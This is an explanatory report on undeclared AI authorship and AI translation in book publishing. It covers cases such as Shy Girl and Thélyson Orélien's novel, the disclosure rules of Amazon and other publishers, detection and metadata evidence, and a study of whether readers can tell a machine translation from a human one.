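# Undeclared AI authorship in publishing and translation: cases, detection and the duty to disclose

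## What is undeclared machine authorship?

Undeclared machine authorship is publishing or selling text that an AI system wrote or translated while telling buyers, or letting them assume, that a person did the work. It became easy after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and cases have since come to light in fiction, translated books, research journals, newspapers and legal documents. Each case involves a developer and a deployer. The developer (in EU law, the provider) is the company that builds an AI system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system professionally, such as a publisher, a law firm or a working author. Disclosure means any statement, to anyone, that someone used AI.

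### One book, from model to reader

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and it gathered more than 4,900 ratings on Goodreads, according to The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*. Orbit, a division of Hachette, published a British edition that autumn. Newswav's *Horror novel reportedly pulled from publication after suspected use of AI* cites an industry figure of about 1,800 print copies sold for that edition. In March 2026 The New York Times gave Hachette what it presented as evidence that Ballard had relied heavily on AI. A day later Hachette cancelled the American edition, due in May, and discontinued the British one, according to Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026). Ballard denies using AI and says that someone who edited the manuscript did.

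If so, the chain begins with the developer of whatever tool the editor used. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers processes the prompts and answers, but cannot tell from them which answers will end up in a novel. If a person runs an open model on a home computer, the developer sees nothing. Developers therefore rely on contract terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbids users to "Represent that Output was human-generated when it was not." Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* is narrower, forbidding only claims that a human alone made the content, and only when they are intended to deceive. Neither clause requires users to tell readers anything or settles whether a name on a cover counts as such a claim.

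Even the author may not know that AI was used. In *A Major Book Release Was Scrapped Due to AI Accusations*, the blogger litlaughluv relays Ballard's statement that an editor used AI without her knowledge. Newser describes this person as a hired editor, while Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) describes them as a friend.

Many novels also pass through an agent, who can question the author, run detection software and still be unsure whether AI wrote the text. In November 2026 Sara O'Keefe, of the London agency Andrew Nurnberg Associates, wrote to colleagues about *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. Kathleen Schmidt reprinted the letter on Substack. O'Keefe had asked Mertens at the outset whether she had used AI, and Mertens had categorically denied it. The agency's contract also prohibited AI for anything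 beyond background research. O'Keefe then ran portions of the novel through two detectors, programs that estimate from a text's wording whether AI wrote it, and both classified it as human-written. A British publisher later tried a third detector, which indicated AI generation, and O'Keefe dropped the author and began unwinding the deals. Mertens denies the allegation and, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, cites drafts, handwritten notes and research.

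A publisher who buys a book through an agent hears about the author's use of AI second-hand. Orbit had been selling *Shy Girl* in Britain for months before it reviewed the text and dropped the book. Bowman, who chairs the AI committee of the Association of American Literary Agents, called transparency "essential for all parties in the publishing process" in Publishers Weekly.

Since September 2023, Amazon has required authors who use its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), to tell it whether a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations, as Cader (2023) reported in *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*. The answer does not appear on the book's sales page, according to *Amazon KDP AI-Generated Content Policy 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor Inkfluence AI. That is a weak source, but Amazon's own rule mentions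 only informing Amazon.

None of these parties had a duty to tell the buyer. Buyers of *Shy Girl* had only the text and each other's opinions to go on, and they were the first to raise the alarm. "Pretty sure this was AI generated," one wrote in a one-star review, and suspicion had circulated online for months before Hachette acted.

### Where assistance ends

Uses of AI in writing range from checking spelling to generating a whole book from a prompt. In AI-assisted text, a person chooses the wording and AI supplies ideas, checks or light correction. Text is AI-generated if a model produced most of the wording, even if a person edited it afterwards. Translation has a common middle case called post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation. The definitions in Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* classify these uses as follows.

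| Use of AI | Who chose the words | Amazon's category |
|---|---|---|
| Checking spelling and grammar | The person | AI-assisted |
| Brainstorming plots or topics | The person | AI-assisted |
| Rewriting a person's draft | Both, in any proportion | AI-assisted |
| Drafting text that a person then revises | Both, in any proportion | AI-generated |
| Translating, with human post-editing | Mainly the model | AI-generated |
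| Writing from a prompt | The model | AI-generated |

The two middle rows are the problem cases. Amazon's test depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the first version. Text that a machine drafted counts as generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". If a person wrote the first version, the author can use AI to edit, refine or otherwise improve it without declaring anything, and Amazon sets no limit on how much the AI may change. A chapter that a model has reworded from start to finish can therefore go undeclared, although the model chose most of its words. *Shy Girl* may fall into this gap, if a person wrote it and an AI tool then revised it.

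O'Keefe's agency draws the line much closer to the spelling check. Mertens admits to using the punctuation, grammar and formatting tools in Grammarly, a writing program, which Amazon would not ask about. Read literally, a contract that permits AI for background research and nothing else could forbid even that. (O'Keefe acted on the detector result, not on the Grammarly use.)

Readers and writers have their own criteria. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave each of 727 American adults a short description of a piece of writing made with AI, cast them as its reader or its writer, and asked whether disclosure was necessary, yes or no. The descriptions varied on four points:

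- whether the writer could have produced comparable work without AI
- how much effort the writer put in
- how deliberately the writer steered the model
- how much of the model's output went into the final text unchanged

Going by the published coefficients, heavy verbatim use multiplied the odds of a reader answering "yes" by about 2.6, while the odds roughly halved if the writer could have managed alone. Neither the writer's effort nor the purpose of the text (to entertain, to teach or to let someone assess the writer) made a measurable difference. An author who pleads long hours of prompting therefore seems unlikely to sway readers.

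Writers were far less inclined to think disclosure necessary, with odds 79.7% lower than readers'. That figure applies only when all four points are low, because the statistical model lets the gap vary with them. When the writer steered the AI closely towards a plan, readers saw less need for disclosure and writers saw more, and the coefficients of Fang and colleagues imply that the gap then almost closes. Readers and writers disagree most about text that the writer did little to steer. The participants were responding to imagined situations, however, and people may behave differently when a real contract or sale is at stake.

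### Declarations, labels and marks

Disclosing AI use to one party does not disclose it to others. A private declaration goes to a publisher, a shop or a court, while a label is visible to the reader. A machine-readable mark is a signal of AI origin that software can read but a reader cannot see. It may be a watermark, which is a pattern in the text's word choices, or provenance metadata, which is signed information attached to a file to record which tool made or changed it.

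Any of these can exist without the others. Amazon's rule produces a declaration but no label. The fan-fiction archive AO3 prompts authors to tag work made with AI as "Created Using Generative AI", as Fang and colleagues describe. Authors add this label by hand, and it leaves no mark in the text. A developer could also watermark everything its model writes, and a novel made from that output might then carry a mark that neither its buyer nor its publisher knew about. Saying that an author "disclosed" AI use therefore means little without specifying to whom and in what form.

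### The older hidden writers

Publishers sold the work of hidden writers long before language models existed. A ghostwriter writes for pay under another person's name. In an essay that Stuff republished, Emily Hodgson Anderson, a professor of English, traced the English term to a 1908 newspaper story about a writer who earned $5,000 for helping a society woman with a book. The trade is much older, and Paralikas (2022), in *Can Ghostwriting Be Considered Consensual Plagiarism?*, points to Lysias, who wrote speeches for others in ancient Athens. Uncredited translation is similar. Publishers have often left translators' names off covers, though buyers generally know that somebody translated the book, even if they don't know who.

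Both practices are broadly lawful, but at least one court has refused to enforce a ghostwriting contract. In *Roddy-Eden v. Berle* (1951), a novelist sued the comedian Milton Berle for refusing to publish a serious novel she had written to appear under his name alone, with the profits split equally. The New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, dismissed the claim. It held the contract void because the two had planned a fraud on the public, taking readers' money by deception. The judge distinguished this from using a pen name, since the person behind a pen name really is the author. The ruling concerned whether a court would enforce such a contract, and ghostwriting has continued. Paralikas records a continuing dispute over whether ghostwriting contracts are valid, partly because some lawyers hold that an author cannot sign away the right to recognition.

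Paralikas argues that consent between the two writers is not enough, because the arrangement also affects the audience. He compares a poem ghostwritten for a famous poet with a legal opinion drafted by a judge's clerks. Readers of the poem expect the poet's own style and don't get it, while readers of the opinion care whether the judge endorsed it, which the judge did. Custom also matters, since nobody is surprised when a politician's speech or a celebrity's memoir is ghostwritten. By this test, AI text in a novel resembles the ghostwritten poem, and there is not yet a settled custom that would lead buyers to expect it.

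Readers may object to machine authorship even when it is declared. In February 2023 Vanderbilt University emailed its students about a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, disclosing in tiny type at the bottom that the message was paraphrased from ChatGPT. Students objected at once, and the university apologised. Anderson reports in Stuff that the students were angry because administrators had used a computer to write a message about community.

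A more practical difference is who answers for errors. A ghostwriter signs a warranty of originality and can be blamed for mistakes, fairly or not. Kristi Noem, the former US homeland security secretary, blamed a ghostwriter for the statement in her memoir that she had met Kim Jong Un. A chatbot signs no warranty, and its developer accepts very little liability. OpenAI supplies its service "as is", requires users to check the output before they share it, and limits its liability, as far as the law allows, to $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. Whoever publishes the text therefore bears almost all the risk. Scholarly publishers reason similarly. According to *The Ghost in the Machine* (Anwar, 2026), they refuse to list AI as an author because it cannot take responsibility, manage conflicts of interest or hold copyright.

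A plagiarist takes credit from another writer, and a ghostwriter gives it up for a fee. A model has no right to credit, so the distortion lies in what the named author gains. People seem more comfortable with this. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2023) reports two studies with 126 participants in all, who often did not name the AI as an author of personalised text it had generated, even though they did not feel that the text was their own. They claimed authorship more readily after AI help than after help from a human ghostwriter. The effect shrank when a list of ready-made answers replaced a blank author field, which suggests that some of the failure to name the AI comes from the form rather than a wish to deceive.

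A ghostwritten book has a human author whose copyright the client can acquire, but AI text may not be protected by copyright at all. US law protects AI output only where a human author determined enough of its expressive elements, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). A person's own text can qualify if it remains perceptible in the output, as can a person's creative arrangement or modification of the output. With current technology, prompts alone do not give the user enough control, according to wording quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). OpenAI assigns its users all its rights in the output, "if any", which settles ownership between company and user but creates no right against anyone else. SmarterArticles' blog essay *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) attributes publishers' alarm to this uncertainty, because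 a publisher pays for an exclusive right but cannot know how much of the text it covers.

### Four separate wrongs

Arguments over a book suspected of undeclared AI authorship usually combine several complaints. One is that the seller deceived the buyer. This can happen without any breach of contract. An author who declares AI-generated text to Amazon has met Amazon's requirement, but the buyer is still not told about it.

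A breach of contract is a matter between the parties who signed the contract. Suppose a novelist has an agreement like the one at O'Keefe's agency, works out a plot with a chatbot, and then writes every sentence unaided. The novelist has broken a promise to the agency, but readers who believe that a person chose the words are correct.

False credit can occur without a machine, as Berle's novel shows. In translation, a publisher may credit a translator for machine output that the translator barely edited, or may leave out the name of a post-editor who rewrote half the book.

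Unchecked errors show a lack of care, which is a separate problem from undeclared machine authorship. Noem's memoir contained one, though its ghostwriter was human, and a text clearly labelled as AI-written may contain invented facts. An editor may also remove every mistake from a generated book and still sell it as a person's work.

The remedies therefore differ. A label informs the buyer, but it does not release an author from a contract or ensure that a date has been checked. Readers can also be harmed when the author is not to blame. If Ballard's account of *Shy Girl* is right, readers unknowingly paid for text that AI had altered, although the author had not set out to deceive them.

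## What happened to novels suspected of being written by AI?

In 2026 three first novels lost a publisher, an agent or a multi-million-dollar deal because someone suspected that AI had written them. None of the authors has accepted the charge. The best-documented case is *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), by Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian writer who has lived in Quebec since 2010.

### From the Goncourt list to a broken contract

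Les Éditions du Boréal, a Quebec publisher, received Orélien's manuscript in September 2025. Grasset published the novel in France on 19 August 2026, according to Le Nouvelliste (2026). *Thélyson Orélien Named to the Prix Femina* (Joseph, 2026) reported that by 8 September it was in the running for the Renaudot, the Femina and the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize.

Later that month, a social-media account called "Balance ton Claude" accused Orélien of using AI. The name plays on Anthropic's chatbot and on "Balance ton porc", the French counterpart of #MeToo. The account alleged that, according to the detector Pangram, AI had written excerpts of the novel "almost entirely" (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026, *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after saying it found evidence*). An accuser can choose the excerpts that score worst, and even a correct result would cover only those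 pages.

The book sold nearly 65,000 copies in six weeks, and sales peaked after the accusations, according to *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* (Pereira, 2026). Some buyers may have been curious to see what a suspected AI novel looked like. By mid-October, Boréal said sales had slowed.

Décrypteurs, the fact-checking team of the broadcaster Radio-Canada, had examined Orélien's earlier writing. He admitted plagiarising passages in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026), a news item from a seller of AI writing software. Plagiarism is much easier to establish than AI use because anyone can compare a copied passage with the original, while AI-generated text usually has no original. The earlier plagiarism gives a publisher some reason to be wary of Orélien's word, but it isn't evidence of how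 he wrote a novel more than a decade later.

The novel stopped being a candidate for the Goncourt in early October. CP24's *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel's origins amid AI allegations* (2026) links this to both the AI allegations and the plagiarism, so the end of the candidacy does not show that AI wrote the book.

Orélien replied on 13 October with a statement, which *Thélyson Orélien répond enfin à la controverse entourant son roman* (Nolin, 2026) printed in full. He wrote that he had begun the novel in Laval in autumn 2017, finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, and then cut scenes, reworked passages and changed characters. He acknowledged using "tools" here and there for research, particularly on foreign idioms, but insisted that no machine had created any of the book's sentences or shaped its story. He apologised without reservation for the plagiarism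 and argued that a youthful mistake was not proof against the novel. He also described weeks of threats and racist harassment.

The most important detail in the statement is the date of the first draft. A draft from 2019 would predate ChatGPT by three years. If Orélien could produce one whose sentences largely matched those of the published book, the accusation would be very hard to sustain. If the sentences differed greatly, the draft would show only that he had started the story himself, since he could have used AI to rewrite it later.

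Boréal could not make that comparison. It said that it would keep the novel on sale but could not independently verify the manuscript's history before receiving it on 12 September 2025 (Glorieux, 2026, *Quebec publishing house stands by author amid AI allegations*). The publisher had been helping Orélien compile evidence for his denial, but CP24 reported on 17 October that he had given up. Boréal respected the decision but said it would have preferred to give definitive answers. Orélien's giving up is weak evidence against him. He was the person best placed to find an old draft, but an innocent author may have lost the files or may refuse to keep answering anonymous accusers.

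### What the file metadata can show

Four days later Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien. In an announcement quoted in La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026), Boréal said that new information "confirmed in recent days" indicated that AI had played a part in the writing process, although Orélien had repeatedly assured the publisher that he had never used it to create the novel. Boréal said it would not reprint the novel or publish anything else by him. The novel had been out of stock, and Boréal had been expecting new copies that same week. The German publisher Rowohlt also cancelled the book.

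Fabris (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman*, reported that the new information came from the metadata of the novel's working files. Metadata are the details that software stores with a document apart from its text, such as its creator's name, the program that made it, and the dates it was created and last changed. Word processors record many of these automatically, and a tool that generates a document may leave its own name among them.

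A trace of this kind links a tool to a file, but an analyst may be unable to tell from it alone whether the tool drafted a chapter, corrected its commas or converted a finished text to another format. It also may not identify who used the tool, which matters when several people have handled the manuscript. Metadata without such a trace would not have cleared Orélien either, because anyone can paste generated text into a new document without the old file's history.

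Boréal said that it could not establish exactly how AI had been used and that there might never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026), which attributes the discovery to an outside analysis. Some news reports were less careful. The first Canadian Press alert, Glorieux-Stryckman's *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after finding evidence of AI use* (2026), stated that the metadata "showed" AI use. A later version changed "showed" to "indicated" and, in the headline, "finding" to "saying it found", which is closer to Boréal's own wording. Euronews' *Thélyson Orélien row* (2026) went further than both versions, stating that the publisher had "admitted" that AI was used.

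Orélien still maintained that he had written the book himself, according to RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026). His account and the publisher's finding may both be true. If he asked a chatbot about foreign idioms and pasted the answers into his working files, AI was part of the writing process but may have written none of the sentences. The traces could equally come from whole chapters that a model drafted. If the analysis is sound, the finding contradicts a promise that he had never used AI to create the novel, though even that depends on whether research counts as creation.

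### Drafts, notes and an agent's doubts

Jerry Falade's first novel sold at auction for a reported $2.4 million before its withdrawal. Globes' *הבינה המלאכותית הכניסה את תעשיית הוצאות הספרים לכאוס* (2026), a Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal feature, opens with what appears to be the same sale, in which the agents secured a deal worth millions of dollars for a first book and cancelled it shortly afterwards. Agents commonly take 15% of an author's earnings, which would be $360,000 here. Agents who give up that much presumably take their own doubts seriously, or fear what will happen if they sell a book they cannot vouch for. Even sincere doubts do not establish who wrote the book, and Falade points to dated drafts as evidence that he did.

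Kathryn O'Connor Mertens also has drafts of *Wild Horse Country*, reportedly eleven, which she offers with her notes as proof that she wrote it, according to The Bookseller. Her agent, Sara O'Keefe, dropped her after a publisher's AI detector contradicted two earlier results that had been in her favour.

That makes more sense as a business decision than as a finding of fact. Agents depend on publishers trusting their recommendations, so O'Keefe could hardly go on recommending a manuscript that a publisher's own test had marked as AI-generated, even if the test was wrong. How much weight to give one detector over two others depends on their accuracy, so counting results cannot settle it.

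Unlike drafts, handwritten notes and research can show only that a person planned a book. That person could still have had a model write the prose, which would make the text AI-generated.

Drafts give more direct evidence of who wrote the wording. If a clumsy sentence in the second draft becomes shorter in the fifth and moves to a different chapter in the eighth, an examiner can follow those changes and ask the author about them. The evidence is weaker if each draft is complete and polished but shares few sentences with the one before, although some people do rewrite that way. A cheat could also fake the drafts by asking a model for eleven versions of a novel, with the roughest first.

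The date stored in a file is poor evidence by itself, because anyone can change a computer's clock. A copy kept by someone else is better, such as an attachment in a friend's email account, a chapter submitted to a writing class or a version history on a cloud company's servers. The value of Falade's and O'Connor Mertens's drafts depends on whether an outsider can confirm the dates and on how closely the versions lead up to the final text. The strongest evidence would be a full draft from before ChatGPT's release, as with Orélien, but a novelist who started writing in 2024 cannot have one, even if they didn't use AI.

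Hachette's withdrawal of *Shy Girl* earlier in the year involved a different kind of evidence. Mia Ballard says that someone who edited the manuscript used AI, so she concedes that AI altered the text. Neither Orélien nor O'Connor Mertens concedes this about the wording of their novels. An admission like Ballard's is stronger evidence than a detector result, but it leaves open how much of the wording AI changed, and an accused author has an obvious motive to blame someone else. It also made Hachette's decision simpler, because the publisher had been selling a book with undeclared AI in it whether Ballard or her accusers were right.

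### Authors and publishers who use AI without telling readers

Coral Hart, who publishes romances for Amazon's Kindle, says openly that she uses AI. She told The Guardian that since 2025 she had produced 370 novels under 21 pen names and earned "high six figures", according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), which quotes the article at length. These self-reported figures amount to about one novel every two days, or one every five or six weeks for each pen name if divided evenly. That is close to the monthly pace that Hart says Amazon's algorithm favours. She says other authors hire more than a dozen ghostwriters to keep up.

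Hart also teaches courses on producing books with AI, and advises other authors not to disclose their AI use unless the law comes to require it. Her reason is that "the minute someone discloses [AI use] they get death threats". An author could follow this advice and still obey Amazon's rule, which requires only a private declaration.

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, pays authors by the page read, so Hart earns nothing from books that readers abandon immediately. Her income suggests that many people keep reading, but they might not have chosen the same books if they had known how she made them. In her advice to other authors, she assumes that many readers would object.

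She is probably far from alone. A study led by Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University, also described in the Guardian article, estimates that about a fifth of recently self-published books contain at least 25% AI-generated text. An estimate across thousands of books can be accurate even if some titles are misclassified, provided that the errors roughly cancel out or the researchers correct for them, but a single misclassified novel can lead to a false accusation against its author.

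WIRED reported in October 2026 that publishers were themselves using AI for cover copy, the sales text on a book's jacket, without disclosing it. Cover copy normally carries no writer's name, so it implies human authorship less strongly than a novel does. Still, people read it when deciding whether to buy a book, and few would suspect that AI wrote it. A publisher that conceals its own use of AI is also in an awkward position when it drops a novelist for doing the same.

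Seventy prominent authors have asked the five largest English-language publishers to pledge not to publish machine-made books. The five gave no pledge, according to the Guardian article. Tess Callero, an agent at Europa Content, wondered in the article whether the publishers think such books could make money in the future. A publisher that has made no public promise about AI can decide each case as it comes, so an author cannot know in advance what it will tolerate.

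### How much proof is enough?

Agents and publishers made the main decisions in these disputes, and they can stop working with someone without meeting a court's standard of proof. In a civil case the accuser generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, but in the book trade the burden has largely shifted to the author. Boréal helped Orélien look for evidence that he had not used AI, and O'Connor Mertens has had to offer her notes and drafts in response to a software result. It is hard to prove that AI was not used, particularly for writers who never expected to need their old files.

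Some of this is reasonable. A publisher about to print and promote a novel has to trust the author, and it can lose that trust on much less evidence than it would need to win a lawsuit. By that standard, Boréal has a fairly strong case for parting with Orélien, provided that the analysis of the files was competent, because the files appear to conflict with his repeated assurances. But Boréal would need to know which passages a model had worded, and how many, to tell readers that AI wrote the novel, and it says it does not know. The public evidence against O'Connor Mertens is weaker, consisting of one detector result that two others contradict. What is known about Falade's novel does not support a conclusion either way.

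The Guardian article also raises the question of whether publishers should withdraw such books at all. The argument against withdrawal is that if an editor liked a novel enough to buy it, the publisher should stand by that judgement. This defends the book's quality, but it does not help a buyer who paid for a person's work and got a model's, or restore a broken promise. A publisher could meet both concerns by keeping the book on sale with an honest label, but it would have to know what to put on the label. In Orélien's case, "AI was used in the writing process" would be accurate on Boréal's account, but readers would not know whether the author had looked up an idiom or generated a chapter.

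Better evidence is easiest to collect before anyone makes an accusation. Boréal knew nothing of the manuscript until it arrived, a year before the dispute. If the publisher had asked then to see the 2019 draft, it could have compared the two texts before committing to the book, and could later have confirmed for Orélien that the draft existed before the dispute.

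## Are readers told when a book was translated by AI?

Readers are usually not told. Amazon labels the e-books that its own AI tool translates, but Harlequin's French parent company and the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning mentioned no label when they confirmed that they were trying AI translation. In the disputes over suspect novels, publishers feared that an author had misled them, whereas a publisher that commissions an AI translation knows that AI was used and only the reader has to guess.

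### From machine draft to credit line

A model first drafts an AI translation from the original text, and some systems use several models that check one another. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with readers that used two models. One wrote a guide to each novel's tone and terminology, and the other translated the text in short pieces. Both then reviewed the pieces and revised the weak ones. Subscriptions to the two models cost $400 for the whole experiment.

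If the publisher pays for post-editing, a translator compares the draft with the original and corrects it. A copy-editor then checks grammar and consistency, usually without consulting the original, so the post-editor may be the last person able to catch a mistranslation that reads smoothly.

Translators disagree about how much work post-editing saves. Peter Breum has post-edited for Nuanxed, a company that had produced more than 900 book translations by April 2025. In The Markup's *Are AI Models Advanced Enough To Translate Literature?* (2025), he says that five hours of post-editing gets as much done as ten hours of translating. Sean Bye of the American Literary Translators Association says that it is often better to start from scratch. For Steve Anderson, who has also worked for Nuanxed, the company's software cut the job from months to weeks, but correcting a poor draft without such software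 probably took at least as long as translating the book himself would have.

The time a translator spends post-editing a machine draft gives a rough idea of how much of the wording is their own. A translator who finishes in half the usual time has probably kept much of the draft, and people also tend to defer to a machine's suggestion once they have seen it. Faster post-editing saves the publisher more, but it also makes the credit "translated by" less accurate.

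The credit line rarely reflects any of this. If it lists the post-editor as the translator, readers will assume that this person chose the words. Nuanxed credits its translators, and its chief executive, Robert Casten Carlberg, describes their work as "a combination of editing and translating". He also told The Markup that the company is "fully transparent with all parties" about its technology, which may not include readers. Omitting the post-editor would hide a person's work and still not tell readers that a machine was used, since many human translators also go uncredited.

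A translator credit can even disguise a book's origin. *Hypnocracy*, a much-cited book on political manipulation, appeared under the name of Jianwei Xun, a philosopher who does not exist, with Andrea Colamedici credited as translator. According to La Voz's *Un filósofo considerado autor del libro del año no existe*, the book resulted from Colamedici's conversations with two AI platforms. The credit made the invented author more believable because readers took it to mean that there was a foreign original.

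### What three companies told readers

Amazon launched Kindle Translate in November 2025 for authors who self-publish through KDP (Amazon, 2025). By June 2026 the tool could translate e-books between English and five other languages (Spanish, German, French, Italian and Portuguese). It is free, and authors may publish the translation without looking at it. They cannot edit the translated text directly, according to Amazon's *Kindle Translate* help page. Authors who know the language well enough to spot a mistake must therefore either accept it or hold the translation back.

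Amazon says that these books are "clearly labeled". Dataconomy's *Kindle Translate lets authors publish AI translated books for free* (2025) reports that the label reads "Kindle Translate". Some buyers may not realise that this product name means AI did the translating. Amazon's *Terms and Conditions for the Beta Version of Kindle Translate* (2025) do not mention the label, so Amazon could apparently drop it without changing its contract with authors.

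The label also covers only translations made with Amazon's own tool. An author who translates a novel with a different AI system only has to make KDP's usual private declaration. Amazon can therefore sell one AI translation with a label and another that looks like a person's work, although it knows the origin of both.

Harlequin has promised its French readers less disclosure. In November 2025 the publisher began telephoning translators of its short Azur romances to end their work. In a press release that December, the French literary translators' association, ATLF (2025), and the collective En chair et en os ("In flesh and bone") said that several dozen people had been called. An outside agency, Fluent Planet, would run the novels through translation software and hire freelancers to post-edit the output. ATLF believed no French publisher had done this on a large scale before.

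HarperCollins France, which owns Harlequin there, disputed part of this account. In Publishers Weekly's *Harlequin France to Test AI Translation* (2026), the company says that it is "conducting tests" with Fluent Planet, whose experienced translators use AI for part of their work, and that no Harlequin collection "has been translated solely using machine translation". This reply is compatible with ATLF's description of a machine draft that people correct. Teach Me Tonight's *Harlequin France and AI Translation* (2025), a blog post that quotes the trade magazine Livres Hebdo, reports that HarperCollins France had already confirmed the agency's takeover of the Azur series.

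The company defended the tests by pointing to falling sales and a cover price of €4.99. It did not say what readers would be told about how the books were translated. If the title page names a freelance post-editor as translator, it will look the same as it did when a person translated the whole novel.

Veen Bosch & Keuning, the largest publisher in the Netherlands, confirmed a smaller trial in November 2024, in which AI translated some Dutch novels into English with the authors' permission and "one editing phase", according to The Bookseller's *Dutch publisher owned by Simon & Schuster to trial using AI* (2024). Publishers Weekly's *Dutch Publisher's AI Translation Plan Sparks Industry Concern* reported that the trial covered fewer than ten titles, all commercial fiction. "It all starts and ends with human action," a spokesperson said. CEATL, the European council of literary translators'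 associations, called this "patently not the case" in its *Open Letter to Veen Bosch & Keuning* (2024). The spokesperson's sentence is literally true, since a person writes the Dutch and a person edits the English, but it leaves out that a model chooses the English words in between. The publisher's statement did not mention a label for readers.

There are few proven cases of a publisher passing off an AI translation as human work. That is weak evidence that the practice is rare, because outsiders would have to recognise AI translation from the text, and they mistake it for human work and vice versa. Argentine readers who disliked a cheap edition of *Pride and Prejudice* blamed AI for the translation. According to El Cronista's *No fue la IA*, the book was translated by Alejandro Pareja, a professional literary translator since 1989, who denied that AI was involved.

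### Can readers tell, and do they mind?

Ferstler and colleagues tested this with 15 recent, acclaimed novels, five each from French, Polish and Japanese. All had a professional English translation published in 2025 or 2026. The researchers had their AI system translate the opening of each book, about 8,000 words, and no one edited the output.

The 15 readers each read between 12 and 120 books a year. Each read both versions of two openings without knowing which was which. Every book had two readers, and the researchers varied the order. After each version, the readers rated it and guessed whether a person or a machine had translated it. They then compared the two. At least a day later, they reread the same pages in passages of about 300 words, with the versions side by side, and picked the one they preferred.

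| Task | Result | Better than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the origin of a single version | 34 of 60 correct | No |
| Pick the machine after reading both | 17 of 30 correct | No |
| Choose which whole excerpt to continue | 19 of 30 chose the human version | Not clearly |
| Choose between short passages | 522 of 772 chose the human version | Yes |

News coverage in December 2026, such as The Publisher's *Readers can't spot AI translations but still prefer humans* (2026), combined results from two different tasks. Readers were not asked to guess the origin of the short passages, and for whole excerpts their preference for the human version was small enough to be due to chance.

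Both results can hold because readers can prefer a text without knowing how machines write, which they would need to know to identify its origin. The readers mostly did not know, so in 28 of the 30 comparisons they assumed that the version they preferred was the human one. All 11 who preferred the machine's version took it for a person's. Of the 19 who preferred the human version, 17 identified it correctly. The other two decided it was the machine's, one because it contained em-dashes, which the reader thought typical of AI.

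Reading passages side by side also exposed flaws that a reader absorbed in a story might miss. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the machine's passages, compared with 12% of the human translators'. The machine's quality also varied more within a book, so a shop's free sample may not be a good guide to the rest. In one novel, *Hooked*, however, readers chose the machine's version of 88% of the passages.

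The experiment was small and covered only the openings of novels. Nobody edited its machine translations, so it cannot show how readers would judge a book that a skilled translator had corrected. The results may also be specific to English. In a side test with two books and five readers, the researchers compared translations into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese. Four of the five readers identified the machine translation, and they chose the human version of 103 out of 111 passages. One Polish reader was certain which was which after about a tenth of the text. Kindle Translate also translates out of English, and Harlequin's romances are translated into French, so the main experiment may make the translations those buyers get seem better than they are. But the side test had just one French reader, who preferred the machine-translated excerpt overall.

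Automatic checks judged the translations less well than readers did. Three widely used quality measures all scored the machine translations above the human ones. Amazon says it automatically evaluates every Kindle translation for accuracy and quality, but doesn't explain how. Its method may be better than those three, but passing an automatic check is poor evidence that people will enjoy the prose. The Publisher summarises an explanation from Vitalii Vlasiuk, an AI engineer and co-founder of the company Transept, who reanalysed the same passages. He found that the AI systems kept 89 to 98% of the units of meaning, while the published translators reworked the text far more. Software that rewards closeness to the original will undervalue that reworking.

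### The translators' demand and the publishers' reply

CEATL's *Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) demands that any use of generative AI in publishing a book "should be clearly stated on the final product". CEATL argues that the machine's first suggestion influences the people who edit it and makes translations more alike. It also rejects the idea that lighter genres, which publishers have tended to choose for AI translation, deserve human translators less. It says everyone involved should answer for their own use of AI.

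The reader experiment gives CEATL a stronger argument than it had in 2023. Buyers mostly can't recognise a machine translation, at least in English, so they can't rely on reading a sample and depend on the publisher to tell them.

Some of the translators' grievances are about work and pay, which a label would not settle. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, more than a third of translators said they had lost work to generative AI. The French associations called Harlequin's plan a betrayal of readers as well as of book workers. They urged publishers not to use machine translation at all, and did not ask Harlequin for a label.

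In Norway, the publishers' association, Den norske Forleggerforening, agreed on a contract addendum with two translators' associations, *KI appendiks til normalkontrakt for oversettelser* (2024). Under it, translators guarantee that they have not used AI beyond a word processor's ordinary functions, and publishers guarantee that they will not run the finished translation through AI. The two sides can agree on exceptions, and the clauses do not require them to tell the reader.

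Publishers reply that AI makes books available that nobody would otherwise translate. Veen Bosch & Keuning chose novels whose English rights it had not sold and did not expect to sell. Amazon says fewer than 5% of titles in its US store have been available in more than one language, and quotes a self-published author who previously could not afford translations. Without AI, a book like that would probably not be translated.

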